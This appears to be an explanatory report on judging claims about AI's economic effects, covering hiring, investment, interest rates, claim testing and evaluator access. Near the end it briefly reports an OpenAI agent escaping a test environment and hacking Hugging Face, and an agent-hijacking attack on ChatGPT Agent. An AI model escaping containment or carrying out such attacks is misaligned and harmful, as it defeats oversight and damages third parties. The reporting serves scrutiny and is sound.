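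A change in tax law that took effect in 2022 also gave American companies a strong reason not to hire programmers. They could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. A firm that had $10 million in sales and spent all of it on programmers' pay would make no profit, but it could deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it would owe about $1.9 million in federal tax on the other $9 million. But the gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly without technology firms. Congress also restored the full deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has kept widening since.

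Education is a harder problem for the study. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the 18-point gap to 9. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, or employers may want fewer graduates for other reasons. The authors reply that education could be how AI has its effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Either could be true, and the data contain few jobs that differ in exposure but not in education, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.

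### Comparisons that could identify the cause

Comparing jobs within the same company can remove the effect of a bad year there. If high interest rates make a bank freeze hiring, it will stop recruiting both young analysts and young security guards. If it stops recruiting only the analysts, the cause is more likely to be something about their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' within-company estimates also point to a decline in exposed jobs, but they are more precise in some samples than in others, and they changed more than the headline result when the researchers improved their data. These comparisons also can't rule out causes that affect particular kinds of work, such as remote working, which makes beginners harder to train. A 2026 study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, based on job adverts and online profiles, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link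 between AI and junior hiring, although it accounts for little in the payroll data.

Counts of people hired are better evidence than job adverts of whether employers still want beginners. Harvard Gazette mentions falls of up to 73 percent in entry-level postings over four years. But four years before that article was September 2022, when hiring was still unusually strong and ChatGPT did not exist, so the figure mixes several causes. AI can also make adverts less informative by letting employers write more of them for jobs they have little intention of filling.

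Starting pay can help show whether employers want fewer beginners or fewer beginners are applying. A shortage of applicants should raise it, while weaker demand should hold it down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between a job's exposure to AI and young recruits' starting pay. This doesn't suggest a shortage of applicants, but it isn't strong evidence of weak demand either, unless employers are slow to adjust salaries. The data also omit bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in some exposed jobs.

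A study by the investment firm Apollo found the reverse pattern. Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) reports that inflation-adjusted pay grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, with no significant effect on employment. This fits the prediction that AI affects wages before employment. But only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the result.

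### Why national and Danish data show less

The Budget Lab at Yale measures how quickly the mix of occupations across the American labour market is changing and compares this with the years after computers and the internet arrived. By mid-2025 the mix had changed slightly faster than in those periods, but the faster change began before ChatGPT, and the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had stayed steady. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's October 2026 analysis still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

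This result is compatible with a serious problem for beginners. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of workers in the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among those exposed young workers would be about 1 percent of total employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19), which a broad measure could easily miss.

A comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, is more troubling. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment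 growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. For now, the 19 percent figure describes ADP's customers, mostly larger firms, and is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

The best evidence against an effect on jobs comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. This let them identify who used chatbots and whose employers encouraged it, rather than infer likely use from an exposure score. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. But their data end in 2024, before agents could do much work alone. A survey of people who already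 have jobs is also poorly suited to detecting a decline in hiring, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

Newer studies of American hiring suggest a real change for beginners. A 2026 working paper by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, based on government records covering most employers, also finds weaker hiring of young people in exposed industries and concludes that interest rates played only a limited role. Those records identify a worker's industry but not their occupation, so they can't separate a bank's programmers from its cashiers. Acemoglu, despite his low forecast for productivity, told CNBC that evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs was mounting. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, however, calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

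Young Americans appear to be finding it harder to enter several occupations that AI can partly do. AI probably contributes, since the gap has kept widening long after the hiring boom ended and is largest where people hand whole tasks to AI. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gap AI causes.

### Rules that make employers report

Giella reports that three states require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. California already requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs. Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds disclosure rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. If AI or other automation caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must begin with the words "This notice is for a technology displacement", according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026). The employer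 must also list the jobs lost, the functions it will automate and the type of technology. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

These notices should be more informative than Challenger's count because they will name occupations and tasks that researchers can check against later hiring. For example, if an employer blames AI for dismissing 200 claims handlers and advertises for 150 a year later, both the notice and the advertisements will be public. Making a false statement to the state is also riskier for an employer than making a vague remark to investors.

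But the law does not define "in substantial part" (National Law Review, *New California Laws Regulate Employers' Use of AI in the Workplace*, 2026), so two companies could report the same layoff differently. Notices are required only for closures, relocations and mass layoffs of 50 or more people, at sites that have employed at least 75. Because the law concerns technology that replaces or automates jobs, a company that cuts staff to pay for AI chips may not have to mention AI. The prominent label also gives employers a reason to find another explanation. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and no company answered yes in the following months. The notices can't show whether AI caused none of those layoffs or employers preferred not to say so.

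Layoff notices also leave out jobs that employers never fill, where the evidence of an AI effect is strongest. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to tell the Labor Department each quarter how many jobs AI had led them to cut, create or leave unfilled. To count the unfilled jobs, a company would mostly have to guess how many people it would have hired without AI. Reports limited to facts would be easier to check. Employers already report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance offices. If they also reported each worker's occupation, researchers could compare hiring by age and occupation across nearly the whole economy without asking employers to name a cause.

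## Investment, share prices and interest rates as evidence

People who think a new economic era has begun often cite investment in AI, because investors who are wrong about AI can lose far more than employers who wrongly blame it for layoffs. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* puts AI spending since 2023 at about $2 trillion and gives an estimate of $5 trillion by 2030.

Technology companies at first paid for most of this out of their own cash flow, but now they borrow much more. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from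 companies with good credit ratings.

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. The hyperscalers owe or have promised more than $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear as debt in their accounts, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Bank added that sharp falls in share prices had so far done little damage to other markets.

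### Whose money is at risk

Spending is a costly signal only if the spender would bear the loss. Suppose a technology company sets up a separate company to own a $10 billion data centre, puts in $1 billion and has lenders provide the rest. If customers never come, the technology company loses $1 billion, or far more if it has guaranteed the loans or signed a long lease. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that large cloud companies often support such separate companies with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, which make the cloud companies' future liabilities hard to assess. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much a technology company would lose if a data centre failed.

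The lenders also risk money, but they don't have to believe in AGI. A bond pays the same fixed sum however well AI does, so someone who lends to Google's parent, Alphabet, only needs to believe that it will be able to repay, perhaps from advertising.

Circular deals make investors appear to risk more money than they do. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy chips that cost $3 billion to make. Newspapers can report a $10 billion investment and $10 billion of sales, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker has lost only the $3 billion it spent making the chips, unless it could have sold them to someone else. Bloomberg reports that Nvidia's habit of backing other companies in the AI supply chain has led to fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" behind a web of such deals.

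Companies may also spend on AI to protect themselves from rivals. If a company with a $1 trillion business sees a 15 percent chance that AI will destroy that business unless it spends $100 billion on its own AI, the expected loss from doing nothing is $150 billion. Spending the money makes sense even though the company thinks AI probably won't destroy its business.

People who invest their own money in AI may be expecting profits rather than a transformation. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin describes a plausible future like the late 1990s, in which AI companies make a lot of money and the economy grows well, but by far less than 30 percent a year. Halperin also points out that people in San Francisco are committing their careers and tens of billions of dollars to the belief that another industrial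 revolution is close. Their career choices are a better sign of sincere belief than corporate spending is, because a career is harder to insure than a data centre.

Jessica Wachter and a co-author argue in a 2026 paper that the level of AI investment and the industry's forecasts together imply expectations of very high but very uncertain economic growth. But according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?*, the AI boom has not raised total American investment, possibly in part because data centres draw money and materials away from housing. If the whole country expected an extraordinary return on new capital, total investment should have risen.

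### Nvidia's autumn

Share prices are a poor measure of AI's progress, even though they change every second and reflect the opinions of people with money at stake. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent and the Nasdaq index 17.9 percent between 6 October and 20 November 2026. During the same weeks, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in late November the Bank of England reported that the capabilities of leading AI models had continued to grow since July.

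Gupta notes in *Nvidia stock crash* that Nvidia had also just announced better earnings than analysts expected. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down on 12 November. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value in a day, then lost much of it within two days as investors worried about tariffs, inflation and spending on data centres (International Business Times, *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*). None of this was news about what AI can do.

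More fundamentally, good news about AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates. Investors value a future profit by discounting it at an interest rate. At 5 percent a year, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today. If AI doubles that profit but also raises the rate to 15 percent, the $200 is worth only about $49 today. The prospect of human extinction would also lower share prices, so a fall could mean either that investors expect less from AI or that they fear it more.

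### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking instead at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Unlike share prices, real interest rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to enrich everyone or to kill everyone.

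The simplest version of the theory is a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The rate at which people discount the future, ρ, reflects both impatience and the risk of not being alive to enjoy it. The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31 percent. A 10 percent yearly risk of extinction would add about 10 percentage points to ρ, and so to the interest rate.

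Investors can observe real interest rates directly because the US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The 10-year bond yielded 2.95 percent above inflation in early December, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). The table's other market figures come from *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (Tipswatch, 2025), *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026), and a German article, *US-Anleihen* (2026).

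| | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10-year bond, record high, January 2000 | 4.41% |
| 10-year bond, November 2025 | 1.84% |
| 10-year bond, early December 2026 | 2.95% |
| 30-year bond, end of 2021 | −0.6% |
| 30-year bond, 23 November 2026 | 3.19% |
| Ramsey rule with 2% growth | 3% |
| Ramsey rule with 30% growth | 31% |

Real rates have risen a lot. An auction of 10-year bonds on 19 November produced the highest yield since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026)). But rates are still close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth. The 10-year and 30-year yields of 23 November together imply an average rate of about 3.4 percent for years 11 to 30, so investors weren't pricing in explosive growth starting a decade later either.

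### Objections to the test

Interest rates may be low because investors haven't thought about transformative AI. When Chow and colleagues first published their argument about rates as an online essay, they accepted that low rates could mean either that transformative AI is far off or that markets badly underestimate it. They reply that rates would still respond if most households were short-sighted, as long as professional investors could see the change coming. Anyone sure that the market is wrong can also bet against it by taking out long-term loans at today's rates, but the bet may take years to pay off, and someone who correctly predicts human extinction wouldn't be alive to collect.

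The formula also assumes that the gains reach the people who save. If AI makes a few owners rich while workers fear for their jobs, those workers may save more, and rates could fall during a boom. The newsletter Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In one, people compete to buy a share of AI's future earnings, which pushes rates up. In the other, the rate on safe loans falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Chow and colleagues answer that in several standard models of unequal risk, rates start lower but still rise with growth. Maresca's second paper shows that this result depends on the model, so inequality is the most serious objection to the test.

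Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. A person who already has three cars gains little from a fourth, but would pay a great deal for a treatment that stopped ageing. Chow and colleagues concede that if AI keeps producing new and highly desirable goods, people would have reason to save for them even as they got richer, so interest rates might not rise. Rates would still rise if people expected human extinction.

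Many other forces move interest rates. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, lists heavy government borrowing (including an American deficit of about 6 percent of GDP), expected increases in central bank rates, and borrowing by the hyperscalers. The last is easy to misread, because AI companies competing for loans push up rates even if no saver expects to be richer.

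Strategists at the bank ING have tried to separate these causes. They attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and roughly 70 percent of that fifth to hopes of faster growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. Hopes of AI-driven growth would then explain about 14 percent of the rise. The 10-year real yield rose 1.1 percentage points over the past year, and 14 percent of that is about 0.15 points. An effect of that size fits a useful technology much better than it fits explosive growth.

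Chow and colleagues also had to show that growth and interest rates are linked in practice, since several earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship. They used inflation-protected bonds and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, whereas earlier researchers had mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation. With these better measures, higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates. But their data include no case of people expecting 30 percent growth, so for growth that fast, the case that matters most, the test relies on theory.

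### How yields respond to new models

If faster AI progress raises expected growth, long-term yields should rise when a company releases a better model. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that they fell around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

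In a simple model, this would mean that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. The growth explanation is hard to believe, because thirty such cuts would total about 1.5 points, most of the normal growth rate of an economy like America's.

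Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations for falling yields, including wealthy owners of AI companies putting their gains into safe bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also argues that falling yields need not mean lower hopes for growth. An AI boom might raise tax revenue and so make government bonds safer. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Björkegren, finds that yields fall after releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves, and rise after releases of open models, which anyone can download.

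Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around AI releases, however, they found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. The fall around AI releases weighs against ING's account, although ING was explaining the more recent increase. Investors evidently react to AI news, but a rise in real rates can't be taken as evidence that they expect explosive growth while the clearest AI news lowers those rates.

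### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Other signs of an approaching explosion should appear in the national accounts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply. The main question was how well information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If firms can keep substituting cheap computing for expensive workers, computing takes over a growing share of production and growth speeds up. But if they always need some of both, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck and holds growth back.

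Nordhaus derived six tests from this idea. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that as a singularity approaches, productivity growth should accelerate and capital's share of national income should rise towards 100 percent. Productivity growth was slowing at the time, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the summary interprets as not before 2100. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, before ChatGPT, so its results are out of date, but the tests are still usable.

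Productivity is now weaker evidence against a singularity than it was. The Chicago Fed puts recent productivity growth at about 2.5 percent a year, up from an average of 1.1 percent before the pandemic. But a singularity requires growth that keeps accelerating, and productivity growth slowed in 2025. Capital's share of output is still far from 100 percent, since workers receive a little over half. If capital's share were 45 percent and rose by half a percentage point a year, it would take 110 years to reach 100 percent. An acceleration would shorten that time, but it would show up in these measures only after it had begun, whereas interest rates should move beforehand.

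### How much doubt a low rate leaves

Real rates of about 3 percent are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth or extinction in the next few decades, but much weaker evidence that they consider these outcomes impossible. The table applies the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, to a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. Growth is 2 percent a year unless an explosion permanently raises it to 30 percent after ten years.

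| Chance investors give to an explosion | Real yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 20.9% |

If a growth explosion happens, people will be so rich that the bond's payment will mean almost nothing to them, so they value the bond almost entirely for the case in which there is no explosion. A 10 percent chance of an explosion therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10 percent, which adds less than 0.4 percentage points to its annual yield over 30 years. A 10 percent chance of human extinction before the bond pays out has the same effect. Ordinary forces moved the 10-year real yield by more than a percentage point in the past year, easily enough to hide either effect.

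Halperin says that rapid but not explosive growth, such as 5 percent a year, would also be hard to recognise from interest rates. The formula gives a real rate of 6 percent for growth of 5 percent, three points above the rate for growth of 2 percent. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have already risen by about that much since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. Yet growth of 5 percent would double the size of the economy in about 14 years.

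## How officials and analysts can assess a claim

An official can't use interest rates to settle a claim that AI has transformed the economy, and every other indicator also misses something. The cases from 2019 to 2026 are more useful together, because they show which kinds of claims held up and what it took to check them.

### The cases compared

| Claim | Gain from overstating | Gain from understating | Best independent evidence | Result |
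|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system is AGI under the OpenAI–Microsoft contract | OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's rights and, from October 2025, save at least $4 billion a year | Microsoft kept its rights and payments; OpenAI kept a partner it relied on | None; the companies published no test for the expert panel to apply | OpenAI never formally declared AGI, and the clause disappeared |
| GPT-6 Astra opened an "AGI era" | A higher value for OpenAI before its share sale | Less alarm and less pressure for regulation | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness; almost no gain on a broad index | A large advance in learning unfamiliar games, but no proof of AGI |
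| Anthropic is below its research threshold (August), then has met it (November) | Investors and recruits | Lower safeguard costs and fewer hints to rivals | METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Near the threshold, on evidence that is mostly secret |
| AI can solve major open problems in mathematics | Prestige and sales | Little | Proofs that anyone can check by computer | True, but weak evidence about office work |
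| AI is already in general use | Subscriptions and funding | Little | Surveys finding use by 45% of US workers, in 6.3% of work hours | Use is wide but shallow |
| AI's productivity gains arrived in 2025 | Attention, and business for firms that install AI | Support for economists with low forecasts | Official growth of 2.3% in 2025, down from 3.2% in 2024 | Not shown so far |
| AI caused a company's layoffs | An excuse for weak sales or overhiring | Calmer customers and staff | Payroll records with a 19% shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs | Weak evidence on layoffs; AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring |
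| Investment on this scale shows that a new era has begun | Higher prices for AI shares | Cheaper shares for later buyers | Real interest rates of about 3% | Investors expect profits but aren't confident of explosive growth |

Most of these claims stretched something true. Astra learned unfamiliar games, the proofs are valid, and more than a billion people use OpenAI's products. Speakers and headline writers went wrong when they drew conclusions about general intelligence or the economy from what a model can do or how many people have tried it.

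Knowing what a speaker wants is not always enough to predict whether they will overstate or understate their progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published a report that, in METR's view, understated how fast the company's research was speeding up.

The cases differ most in who could check the claim. Anyone with a computer could run the check on the Riemann proof, and anyone with the official statistics could redo Brynjolfsson's calculation. Only a small team saw the evidence on Anthropic's research speed, and no panel ever examined a system under the Microsoft contract. That contract's definition of AGI had the worst test of these cases, even though billions of dollars a year depended on it.

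Few of the speakers named a result that would prove them wrong. Brynjolfsson did in his bet with Gordon, and ARC Prize said in advance what a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a software company tells a government benefits agency that its AI agent has "reached the level of a senior caseworker". The company wants a contract for the agent to decide 200,000 appeals a year.

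As it stands, the claim can't be shown to be false, because the company could choose the cases and the caseworkers afterwards. The agency should rewrite it to specify the work, the comparison and the conditions. For example, the rewritten claim might be that on 500 closed appeals chosen at random, without human help and for less than $20 each, the agent reaches the right decision at least as often as the agency's senior caseworkers do. If the company won't accept any version that it could fail, the agency has learned something about the claim without running a test. An analyst who can't question the speaker can write down the weakest and strongest reasonable readings of the claim and assess both.

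The rewritten claim is about capability and reliability. Evidence that 40 other agencies have bought the agent is about use, and a fall in the cost of running an agency is an economic effect. Neither shows that the agent decides appeals correctly. Asking which of these four things the evidence measured would have cleared up much of the confusion in the real cases.

The agency then needs to know who gains from each answer. The company wants the contract, an official who championed the project wants it to succeed, and caseworkers may want it to fail. The agency should also ask what the person making a claim would lose if it were false. It can increase the company's potential loss by paying only for correct decisions or by writing a refund into the contract. A company that refuses those terms may just be cautious, but its claim is still weak evidence because it would lose little by being wrong.

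In a fair test, the agent and the caseworkers get the same files, and the graders don't know who wrote which decision. The agency should choose the cases, record the harness, and find out who paid for any outside benchmark the company cites. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, describes how OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a different version. A buyer who relied on these scores would have misjudged how independent the test was, though neither episode shows that the scores were false.

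The size of the test matters as well. If the agent gets 95 percent of 500 cases right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2 percentage points. With 50 cases it is about 6 points, too wide to distinguish a good caseworker from a mediocre one. Rare but serious mistakes are harder to detect. If the agent makes none in 500 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.6 percent (by a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases). At that rate, serious mistakes would affect 1,200 people across 200,000 appeals.

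The company may also point to another agency whose backlog fell by a third in the year it bought the AI agent. Before crediting the AI, an analyst should check whether the backlog was already falling, whether that agency had hired staff, and whether fewer people had appealed. It would be better still to compare offices that received the AI agent with similar offices that did not. Questions about timing also weakened the claims about national productivity and young workers' jobs.

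Finally, the agency should decide what each result would mean before it sees any. It might reject the agent if it scores below 90 percent, run a larger trial if it falls just short of the caseworkers, and begin a supervised rollout if it matches them without a serious mistake. The agency should also limit how long the result counts, perhaps to six months. A failure in 2026 may be a poor guide to the model on sale in 2027, and if a company updates its agent after passing, the agency has not tested the version being sold.

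### How far a statement should change a judgement

Often nobody can run a test in time, and an analyst has to decide how much a speaker's word is worth. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

The figures in this example are illustrative. An analyst starts by giving a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A chief executive with shares to sell then makes the claim. Such an executive would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false, so the statement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. The analyst multiplies the odds by 1.5 to get 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27 percent.

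The next example also starts from a 20 percent probability that the claim is true, but this time the company makes an admission that harms it. Companies rarely do this, so the chance of such an admission might be 20 percent if the claim is true and 2 percent if it is false. Because the admission is 10 times as likely if the claim is true, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, and the probability rises to about 71 percent. The table adds two variations, and every row starts from 20 percent.

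| What the analyst observes | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-serving claim | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| An admission against interest | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |
| An "admission" that also advertises the product | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
| No claim from someone who would gain by making it | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

A company's warning that its model is dangerous seems to belong in the second row if you consider only regulation, but in the third if you also consider investors. This is why it's worth working out a speaker's interests carefully. The last row applies to OpenAI's failure to declare AGI formally, though that silence was weaker evidence than the table implies, because OpenAI also had reasons not to antagonise Microsoft.

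Repeated claims provide less evidence than they seem to when the people making them are not independent. Five independent self-serving claims would each multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability to about 65 percent. But five executives who own shares in one another's companies and have read the same benchmark result are hardly independent. If each would repeat whatever the others said, their five statements provide about as much evidence as one, and the probability stays near 27 percent.

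The rule can't supply the ratios, and two honest analysts may choose different ones. It does make them state where they disagree.

### Government testers and duties to disclose

Officials can consult government testers instead of relying on a company's word. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employ specialists who test models, mostly for security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic has given both organizations access to its systems at several stages of development.

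A clean result from a short test is weak evidence of safety, because uncovering a danger can take time and skill. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. Its staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone take over the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

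The institutes' work does not address most claims that advanced AI has arrived. A model's skill at breaking into computers is a poor guide to whether it can run a payroll department. The agreements are also voluntary, and the two companies' favorable accounts of them are not independent evidence of how well they work.

Disclosure laws can make companies reveal information they would prefer to keep private. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether they understate or overstate the risk. But incident reports are confidential, and the state's first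 anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so the public has had little chance to learn from them.

Securities law has led companies to disclose more, including Anthropic's figures on customers who pay by use and its statement that it had met its research threshold. But the filing did not include the measurements behind that statement. These rules are meant to protect investors, so they do little to reveal facts that matter to the public but don't affect the share price.

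### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received access to a model for a limited time and negotiated what they could publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's account of the test. At the top of the page, METR disclosed this requirement and warned that its measurement depended heavily on its methodological choices.

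In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The pressure to do so came partly from a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated but had only six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

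Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

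METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the scheme look more independent than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

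Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Funding remains a problem, though. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, but concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent work. Accenture may evaluate AI well, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt it, and a finding that AI is unsafe or unready could reduce those sales.

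OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate agreement.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
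| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; nothing published about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full, unredacted report, including material the public can't see.

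Apollo works under an unusual rule about interviews with OpenAI employees, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep Apollo from reporting a problem that an employee knows about but no document records.

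In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed considered the new terms a retreat from that promise.

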